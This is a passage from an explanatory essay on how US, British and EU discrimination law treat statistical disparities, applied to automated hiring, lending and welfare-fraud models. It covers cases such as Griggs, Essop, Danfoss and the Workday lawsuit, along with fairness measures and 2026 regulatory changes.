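| 15.4% (county and city) | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations |

The Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that hiring had ignored race. By that rule, the 15 hires are weak evidence that race affected hiring when compared with the county figure, and very strong evidence when compared with the combined figure. With a benchmark of just over 6%, the gap would exceed two standard deviations.

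The district's whole teaching staff showed a larger disparity. In 1972–73, 16 of its 1,107 teachers were Black, more than six standard deviations below what even the county benchmark predicted. But Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, had covered public employers only since March 1972, so the staff figures partly reflected hiring from before the law applied. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the proper comparison.

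Stevens dissented. He noted that about a third of the district's new teachers lived in the city, which suggested the city belonged in the comparison. He thought even the county figure tended to support the government's case. One of his law clerks had calculated that race-blind hiring would produce a shortfall that large only about 5% of the time.

A calculation like this tests only whether chance could explain a gap. It can't show whether the gap arose because a head teacher was biased or because a neighbouring city recruited Black teachers more actively. The Court noted that figures on who had applied would be very relevant, but the record contained no clear figures. An employer that uses a model to screen applications would usually have a record of who applied, although it may not know their race.

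### Intent without a disparity

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case closely related to the question of whether the absence of a gap disproves discrimination (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland.

About a decade ago, the county revised its admissions policy to consider the poverty level of applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American pupils at the selective schools fell. Under a later version, the county chose pupils by lottery from those who had scored high enough on standardised tests, but it required higher scores from pupils at richer schools, which many Asian Americans attended. A group of parents sued in 2020, arguing that the county had designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans.

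The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not under-represented compared with their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who say that a neutral policy targeted their group must show this kind of disproportionate harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group makes up 30% of applicants, and that its share of admitted pupils falls from 45% under an old policy to 35% under a new one. The group is still over-represented relative to the applicant pool, but it has lost almost a quarter of its places. The applicant pool is a good benchmark if every group is equally qualified. But if this group had 45% of the best-qualified applicants, the county could hold its members to a stricter standard and still admit them at an above-average rate. A lender can hide a double standard behind equal approval rates in the same way.

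The fall from 45% to 35% wouldn't prove intent either, because a school might drop an exam or admit more poor pupils for reasons unrelated to race. The parents argue that courts should also consider other evidence of intent. They say the current test would let a government set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The county replies that its policy is a "colorblind lottery". ABC News expected the Court to hear arguments in the following months.

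### The first step of an impact claim

Disparate impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and a general intelligence test, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held that this was not a defence, because Congress had been concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. Congress wanted employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", but they could keep requirements related to the work.

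In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held that an employer can be liable for an unfair step in its selection process even if the overall result is fair. A state agency gave a written exam to candidates for promotion, and 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the White candidates. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White candidates. Black candidates who had failed the exam could still sue over it, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates didn't remedy the harm to those who had failed. An employer that uses a model to reject applications therefore can't defend the model solely by citing the mix of people it hires.

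A claimant can't simply point to the make-up of a workforce. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-White and whose other workers were mostly White. The Court required the workers to identify the particular practice that had caused the imbalance. It also made claims harder to win by leaving the burden of persuasion with the workers even on the question of whether the practice was justified. Congress reversed that second part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and set out three steps:

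1. The worker must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

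The Act normally requires workers to identify the practice they are challenging, but they may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. This exception could matter for a model whose predictors interact in complicated ways, since nobody may be able to tell which predictor caused the gap.

Suppose an employer sorts job applicants into the same three bands as the lender, based on their chance of doing well, and accepts the top two. It accepts 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Applicants from group B could meet the first step by linking the gap to the threshold. The employer could reply that the groups differ in the share of members who would do well. This base-rate argument is relevant at the second step, where the employer must show that the score predicts job performance. At the third step, the applicants might show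 that other records could have identified good candidates in the bottom band, as rent records did for the lender, and reduced the gap from 30 points to 18. The employer could then lose even though it applied one threshold to everyone and its scores were accurate.

### Causing a gap and creating a difference

In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act. A non-profit group in Dallas argued that the state's way of awarding tax credits concentrated subsidised housing in minority neighbourhoods. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were White, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that a statistical gap is not enough unless the claimant identifies a policy that caused it. The case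 returned to the trial court, where the group lost because it hadn't identified such a policy.

"Cause" can be read in two ways. On the broader reading, a threshold causes a gap in approvals if fewer people from one group can meet it. On the narrower reading, the defendant must also have caused the underlying difference between the groups. Critics of disparate impact support the narrower reading by citing the Court's statement that the causation requirement protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create.

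That reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power didn't cause the differences in schooling that left fewer Black people in North Carolina with diplomas, but its diploma requirement turned them into a difference in jobs. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a federal appeals court let Latino tenants challenge a rule requiring proof of legal residence, although the landlord hadn't caused their greater difficulty in providing it. If courts adopted the narrower reading, an accurate model with one threshold would rarely be open to challenge, because someone other than the model's user usually caused the difference in base rates.

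### Workday

The best-known American case over hiring software is still at an early stage. Workday sells software that many large employers use to screen applications. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40 and has a disability.

In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim continue. She gave weight to the number of rejections and to the timing of one, which arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, and suggested that no person had read the application. At this stage a court asks only whether the allegations are plausible. To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the software caused a gap among comparable applicants.

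The claims have since grown. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin ruled in June 2026 that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability. But she dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

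Workday denies the allegations and says its software considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. That responds to a claim of disparate treatment but not to one of disparate impact, since Duke Power's diploma rule wasn't based on race either. The company also says it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Those tests would be more useful evidence if they covered the same jobs and applicants as the lawsuit. According to Claims Journal, experts say such cases are scarce partly because applicants don't know when an employer has used AI to reject them.

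### Does the law presume discrimination from a gap?

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, describes disparate impact as a theory under which differences in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, issued in August 2026, presents the arguments for that view at length.

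Almost every requirement affects some group more than another. The law professor Gail Heriot, whom the FTC quotes, has offered $10,000 to the charity of anyone who can name a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any racial, religious, ethnic or sex group, and says she hasn't had to pay. The agency argues that if nearly everything an employer does can satisfy the first step, officials can choose whom to pursue. It adds that the business necessity defence often gives little protection, so employers can reliably avoid a claim only by balancing the numbers by race.

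*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the critics' main example of this pressure. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate impact law often requires employers to base decisions on their racial results, and predicted that the law would come into conflict with the Constitution.

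The Office of Legal Counsel developed this argument in its June 2026 opinion. It concluded that the law is constitutional only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. A claim should therefore fail if the employer's practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose. Tests, background checks and diploma requirements would be presumed to be job-related, and claimants would have to prove that an alternative worked just as well.

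This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the statute. The 1991 Act requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, but a presumption in the employer's favour moves much of that burden back to the worker. The interpretation also makes *Griggs* harder to explain, because the Court ruled against Duke Power after the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of such intent, since the company had rigidly segregated jobs and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect.

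According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the Office has no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. *Ricci* supports them in one respect, because it shows that employers cannot safely avoid liability by balancing results by race. The Court held New Haven liable for disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

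The executive order's description of the legal test is wrong. A gap alone doesn't satisfy the first step, and an employer who shows that its practice is job-related will win unless the worker identifies a suitable alternative. The law professor Michael Selmi found in 2006 that plaintiffs won only a minority of the reported disparate impact decisions he reviewed. His finding doesn't show how much pressure the law puts on employers, because many disputes end before a judge decides them, and an employer might change a good test to avoid the cost of defending it.

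The critics have a point about the burden of proof. Once a worker connects a practice to a gap, the employer must justify the practice, even though no one has shown that the employer did anything wrong in the ordinary sense. Supporters accept this because they regard needless exclusion as wrong whatever the motive. On that view, the law requires a reason for a practice that keeps people out, and it doesn't infer intent from the gap.

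A more technical objection is that an employer looking for a practice with less impact can reach opposite conclusions by comparing pass rates and failure rates. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* gives the example of a test that 80% of White candidates and 63% of minority candidates pass. Lowering the cutoff raises these rates to 95% and 87%. The minority pass rate goes from 79% of the White rate to 92%, so the impact appears smaller, but the minority failure rate goes from 1.85 times the White rate to 2.6 times, so the impact appears larger.

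The ambiguity comes from comparing ratios. The lower cutoff excludes 13 of every 100 minority candidates instead of 37, and it narrows the gap in pass rates from 17 percentage points to 8. A court would need to say which measure it was using and why.

### The position in December 2026

The executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Several agencies have gone further, but their power to change the law depends on where each rule comes from.

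| Law | What it covers | Main basis for impact claims | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII | Employment | The statute, as amended in 1991 | Federal enforcement has largely stopped, but workers can still sue |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | The Supreme Court's 2015 interpretation | Private claims are still available |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending of all kinds | A regulation and a disputed reading of the statute | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed the rule, and lawsuits challenge the change |
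| Title VI | Programmes that receive federal money | Agency regulations | The Justice Department has removed its rule |

The gap between enforcement and law is widest in employment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints under Title VII, stopped investigating those based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel for its opinion.

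In October 2026 the EEOC also revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. It sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, which contain the four-fifths rule for judging the size of a gap (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The law firm Ogletree reported that the rescission was planned to take effect in January 2027. In a separate dispute over whether to keep collecting workforce demographic data, Kotagal argued that investigators and employers need such data to measure disparate impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

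Title VII remains in force. The Office's opinion does not bind anyone outside the executive branch, and Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still be liable. Workers must file a complaint with the EEOC before suing. They can go to court after it closes the case, but they lose the help of a federal investigation, which matters most when the employer holds all the data. Employers may use the Office's arguments to ask judges to narrow the law.

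Title VI covers federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people can't sue to enforce its disparate impact regulations. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its own regulation, which had applied to police forces and courts that received the department's money. A person affected by a police model therefore can't rely on the department to enforce that rule, and can't sue under it either.

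Credit falls between these two cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which removed disparate impact from Regulation B, and the FTC both argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FTC relies on the Act's prohibition on "discriminat[ing] against" applicants, which doesn't mention effects. The older regulation was based on the Act's legislative history, in which Congress referred to *Griggs*.

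The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued the Bureau on October 29. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second challenge. The plaintiffs also object to the Bureau's narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and its new limits on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to Rouzer. The old rule on disparate impact could return if they win. Even if they lose, borrowers could still ask a court to read the Act differently, and mortgage applicants could bring a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act.

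The FTC's statement has less legal effect. The agency announced that it will no longer bring disparate impact claims, but by its own terms the statement doesn't bind the agency or the public, and it doesn't override other laws. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* notes that the FTC will continue to bring disparate treatment claims against lenders.

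Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026, to allow time for changes. The 2024 text defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so a gap between groups would not have met the definition by itself.

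## What a disparity proves in British and European law

Most discrimination claims in Britain rely on the Equality Act 2010, much of which comes from European Union law. Three of its sections determine what a gap between groups can prove.

Section 13 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A good motive is no defence, and direct discrimination can be justified only in age cases. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim for free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the rule mentioned only pension age. Deleting sex from a model's data therefore wouldn't protect a firm that kept an exact substitute for it.

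Section 19 covers indirect discrimination. A rule or practice is unlawful if it meets four conditions:

1. The defendant applies it, or would apply it, to everyone.
2. It puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The defendant can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Since 2024, section 19A has also let people outside the group claim if they suffer the same disadvantage. A White applicant from a mostly Black neighbourhood might use it to challenge a lender's reliance on postcodes.

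Under section 136, if a court could conclude from the facts, in the absence of any other explanation, that discrimination occurred, it must do so unless the defendant shows otherwise. In a direct discrimination claim, a gap alone usually isn't enough to shift the burden of proof to the defendant. The Court of Appeal held in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) that a difference in status and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible. A gap counts for more in an indirect discrimination claim.

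### A test whose effects nobody could explain

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), 49 Home Office staff challenged a general skills test they had to pass to be eligible for promotion. According to the judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), minority ethnic candidates passed at 40% of the rate of White candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37% of the rate of younger ones. Both gaps were very unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody knew what caused them.

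The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why the test disadvantaged them, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that no British definition of indirect discrimination had ever expressly required such an explanation. For example, there is no accepted explanation for why women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, but a job that required a high grade would still disadvantage women.

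The cause also doesn't have to be unlawful or within the employer's control. A minimum height rule disadvantages women, even though employers didn't cause the average height difference between women and men. British law thus rejects the narrower reading of causation, favoured by some American critics, that makes defendants answer only for differences they created. The three-band lender couldn't defeat a claim at this stage by pointing to different base rates.

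The ruling left open whether the test was unlawful. The claims went back to an employment tribunal, where the Home Office could still justify the test, or show that a particular claimant had failed for another reason, such as not preparing. Lady Hale saw "no shame" in having to justify a rule, and said there may be very good reasons for some rules, such as fitness standards for firefighters.

The same judgment decided the case of Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain. The Prison Service paid chaplains more the longer they had served, but had employed salaried Muslim chaplains only since 2002. In 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. A Muslim and a Christian who had started on the same day and had the same appraisals earned the same. An appeal tribunal had therefore compared only chaplains hired since 2002, and found no indirect discrimination.

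The Supreme Court held that the comparison had to include everyone affected by the pay scale. Leaving out the longest-serving chaplains would have hidden the effect of rewarding long service, just as controlling for diplomas would have hidden the effect of Duke Power's diploma rule. Naeem still lost, because the employment tribunal had found that the remaining disadvantage was necessary while the Prison Service moved to a shorter pay scale.

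### Danfoss and opaque systems

In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Danish company that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added supplements for qualities such as flexibility, training and seniority. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average, and the women couldn't tell how the company had calculated the supplements. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it isn't discriminating. Workers would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

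People rejected by a secret or very complicated model face a similar problem. By analogy, if the model's results show a large gap, the firm could have to justify them, which would be hard if it didn't understand its own model. *Essop* may offer British claimants a simpler route. The Home Office staff challenged the requirement to pass a test without knowing why it produced the gap. Applicants could likewise challenge the requirement to reach a certain score without knowing how each predictor affects it.

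A gap between two groups of loan applicants would be weaker evidence against a lender than the pay gap in *Danfoss* was against the employer. The men and women in *Danfoss* were in the same pay grades, and the Court thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so if a supplement for quality systematically favoured men, the employer must have misapplied it. A court can't assume that two groups of loan applicants are equally likely to repay. However, the lender would hold the repayment records needed to explain the gap.

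European data protection law can give claimants some of the missing information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula wasn't enough. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show how a model treats groups, so a claimant would still need figures for other applicants.

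The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose rulings aren't binding, has looked at algorithms' results for whole groups. In February 2025 it found that Meta's system for showing job adverts on Facebook indirectly discriminated by sex because it showed adverts for stereotypically female jobs mainly to women. Earlier, as Weerts and colleagues describe, the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute replied that this wouldn't be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

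### A true difference that insurers may not use

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from charging women and men different premiums, but let countries make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex affected risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exception with effect from December 2012. It did so because an exception with no time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment, not because insurers' statistics were inaccurate.

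Insurers could still use information more directly related to risk, such as how far someone drives. The principle doesn't cover every characteristic, since British financial firms may use age to price risk.

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) warn in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* that a ban on using sex may not benefit women when a model makes the lending decisions. If women repay more often than men with similar finances, for instance, a model that ignores sex will underestimate women's creditworthiness. In the paper's sample of car loans from a European bank, gender was statistically significant in a model of credit risk, but removing it left the model's accuracy unchanged.

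### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a way to decide which part of a gap should worry a modeller under British law. They start with three quantities for each person *i*:

- The true probability, *π*ᵢ, is the person's chance of the outcome given all the facts that really affect it.
- The estimate, *π̂*ᵢ, is the probability that the model calculates from the information it has.
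- The estimation error is the difference between them, *ε*ᵢ = *π̂*ᵢ − *π*ᵢ.

They also sort information about people by its legal role. Protected features, *x*ₚ, include race and sex. Legitimate features, *x*ₗ, are those a true model of the outcome would include, such as income in a model of loan repayment. Non-legitimate features add no predictive information once the legitimate ones are known. Hair length, for example, is associated with gender but has no plausible effect on repayment. A postcode may be legitimate for flood insurance but not for university admission.

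Conditional estimation parity requires that

*E*[*ε* | *x*ₚ, *x*ₗ] = *E*[*ε* | *x*ₗ],

where *E* means the average. In words, among people with the same legitimate features, the model's average error should be the same for every protected group.

Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and debts, the true chance of repaying is 80% in group A and 75% in group B. The model estimates 80% and 69%. Of the 11-point gap between the estimates, 5 points are a true difference and 6 are error. If the groups are the same size, the average error is −3 points, and each group's error is 3 points away from that average. Sargeant and Magnusson want the modeller to make this distance as small as possible.

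If two groups' true chances were equal, the whole gap between their estimates would be error, and the modeller could aim for equal average estimates among people with the same legitimate features. If the true chances differ, forcing the estimates to match could harm the group it was meant to help, for instance by giving people loans they can't repay. Sargeant and Magnusson therefore think a disparity carries little legal weight without its context.

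Sargeant and Magnusson hold the modeller responsible for estimation error because it results from choices about data, predictors and methods. The modeller didn't create the uncertainty that would remain even with perfect information, such as whether a borrower will lose their job. Sargeant and Magnusson don't expect courts to impose liability for every error, but they think that if an error harmed one group enough, a court would look at what the modeller had done to find and reduce it. They knew of no reported British court decision on a comparable algorithm when they made this prediction.

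### How well the framework fits the law

Conditional estimation parity can detect a fault that calibration misses. The lender that gave everyone their neighbourhood's average had calibrated scores. But among people with a 90% chance of repaying, those scores were 16 points too low for group A and 31 points too low for group B. An auditor with the applicants' financial details could see this difference.

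Conditional estimation parity doesn't help with the lender that ignored rent records. In both groups, people in the bottom band with an 85% chance of repaying received a score of 40%, which was 45 points too low, so the lender satisfies the measure. Yet group B lost more loans than group A because the lender ignored the records. Sargeant and Magnusson's separate advice to make the model as accurate as possible would cover this case.

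True probabilities also can't be observed, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. An auditor can compare a group's average estimated probability of repaying with the share of its members who repaid, but any mistakes in the records will affect the comparison. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that estimation error is hard to measure.

Someone must also decide which features are legitimate. In *Naeem*, chaplains with the same length of service and appraisals earned the same, so treating length of service as legitimate would have left no pay gap to explain. The Supreme Court instead required the Prison Service to justify rewarding long service. Classifying a predictor as legitimate at the outset can mean assuming that its use is justified, a question that section 19 leaves until the justification stage.

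A real difference between groups does not defeat a claim of indirect discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a shop manager who sets a minimum height so that staff can reach high shelves. Even if the manager measured everyone's height perfectly, the rule would exclude far more women than men. The manager would have to justify the rule, and the justification would be weak if the shop could buy a stepladder instead.

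Similarly, the claimants in *Essop* didn't have to show that the test underrated anyone. Sargeant and Magnusson are right that a raw disparity doesn't establish final liability. But once claimants connect a disparity to a rule and show that the rule disadvantaged them, British law requires the defendant to justify the rule, even if nobody has found an estimation error.

A real difference between groups can help the defendant at that point. Weerts and colleagues note that differences in education could justify a hiring procedure in European law even if past discrimination helped cause them.

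### The Finnish credit case

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, did not ask about his income and refused, although neither its own records nor the credit register showed that he had ever missed a payment. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the scoring system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were among people of the applicant's sex, age, first language and area.

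Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which ruled against the lender in March 2018. Sargeant and Magnusson set out how it assessed each piece of information:

| Information | Lender's use of it | Tribunal's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | Men got fewer points than women | EU law prohibits using it as an actuarial factor in financial services |
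| First language | Finnish speakers got fewer points than Swedish speakers | It divided people along ethnic lines without an acceptable reason |
| Age | It affected the score | Not legitimate here, though it might be for young people with little credit history |
| Place of residence | The applicant's rural area counted against him | The lender had no evidence that it indicated a resident's ability to repay |
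| Income, spending, debts, assets and employment | Ignored | The lender should have considered such information |

The man would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language, so he didn't need figures on approval rates to prove discrimination.

The lender defended its method on economic grounds, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that this meant assessing the applicant's own finances and payment history. A lender could not rely solely on how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. The tribunal ordered the lender to stop using the method and set a fine of €100,000 if it did not comply. The lender did not appeal.

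Finland's Non-Discrimination Act made some of these claims easier than they would be in Britain because it lists language as a protected characteristic (Finlex, the Finnish legal database). The British Act doesn't, so a claimant in Britain would probably have to argue that a language rule indirectly discriminates by race.

Sargeant and Magnusson treat the case as a failure of conditional estimation parity. That description fits the lender's neglect of income and debts, which left it with poor estimates of individuals, but is less apt for its use of sex. According to AlgorithmWatch, men in Finland default more often than women, and the tribunal didn't need to find otherwise. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that sex should not be part of the true model because the law prohibits using it, but a legal prohibition can't change anyone's probability of repaying. As in *Test-Achats*, the objection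 to using sex applies even if the estimates are accurate.

### Why European tests resist automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that no fixed statistical rule can capture European discrimination law. Judges decide which groups to compare, how large a gap must be to count, and what evidence to admit. Their decisions can depend on how serious the harm is, whether it falls on a minority, and what injustices exist in the country concerned. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and think its flexibility is deliberate and valuable.

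It also has drawbacks. National courts use inconsistent tests, and a developer can choose whichever fairness measure makes its system look best. People may not notice discrimination by an algorithm, because they hear no prejudiced remark and don't see how others were treated.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard piece of evidence. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, among people who are alike in other relevant ways. Without adjusting for any other characteristic, group B makes up 71% of the people the three-band lender refuses and 38% of those it accepts. Adjusting for the lender's bands removes the disparity, because the lender treats everyone in a band the same way. A judge would still have to decide whether that adjustment was fair, and Wachter and colleagues intend their measure to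 inform this decision without replacing it.

### The AI Act's data duty

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties apply even if no one has complained. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

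This duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for these uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 10 doesn't prohibit training a model on data in which groups differ. A provider has to decide whether a difference is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, which raises the same contextual questions that Wachter and colleagues describe.

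A provider also cannot always respond to a disparity by making selection rates equal. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a policy that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in areas where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy that allowed exceptions for individual men. Weerts and colleagues think courts would probably reject a fairness adjustment they saw as a rigid quota.

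### The UK welfare department's fraud model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to people claiming the benefit Universal Credit. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assessed the model's fairness for the year to March 2025 using two ratios. One compares how often the model refers requests from different groups, and the other compares how often those referrals are correct, meaning that staff refuse the payment.

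| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct referral ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Those not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

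The department treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it because the ratios for older people and non-UK nationals were inconsistent. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random checks. When staff approved a referred request, the typical delay was one day.

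The results for people aged 45 to 65 are the most worrying. The model refers them more often than people aged 35 to 44, and their referrals are correct less often. Under Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, this pattern is evidence of discrimination. If the department uses the same threshold for everyone, a likely explanation is that the model overestimates older claimants' risk, which Sargeant and Magnusson would call estimation error.

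The department's rule is too lenient in other cases. It counts the figures for couples as consistent because both ratios are below 1. But referrals of couples are correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people, which could mean that the model refers couples on weaker grounds. Infra-marginality could also explain the figures, so they are inconclusive.

Referrals can burden one group more even when they are equally accurate for both. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and half of those referrals are correct, 50 are mistaken. At the published ratios, it would refer 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, and about 117 of those referrals would be mistaken. Different rates of fraud could account for this without any fault in the model. But the department might still have to justify the practice under section 19 if a court considered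 the extra checks a particular disadvantage.

Section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality, so the department is wrong to say that nationality is not a protected characteristic. As a result, it described age as the only protected characteristic it had measured, even though it had also published a large disparity by race.

In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without taking action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Confidential information from the department had satisfied the IMA that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That helps to answer a claim of direct discrimination, but it doesn't explain why the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often, or show that the practice is justified.

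The Department for Work and Pensions didn't test its Universal Credit anti-fraud algorithm for disparities by sex or ethnicity, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International objected that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Missing data may not excuse a public body, since it has a separate duty to consider how its policies affect equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

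The department is now testing another model, which would select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. Staff can prevent a wrongful refusal, but only after the model has selected whom to investigate.

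## Auditing a deployed model: the size of the gap and the available alternatives

The Department for Work and Pensions made up its own rule for deciding which ratios were worrying. American employers and software companies usually borrow one called the four-fifths rule. It divides a group's selection rate by the rate of whichever group the employer selects most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group.

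American employment guidelines treat a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The employer that sorted applicants into the same three bands as the lender accepted 80% of group A and 50% of group B. With a ratio of 0.625, it fails the four-fifths test, even though its scores were accurate and it used the same threshold for both groups.

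### A rule of thumb for busy officials

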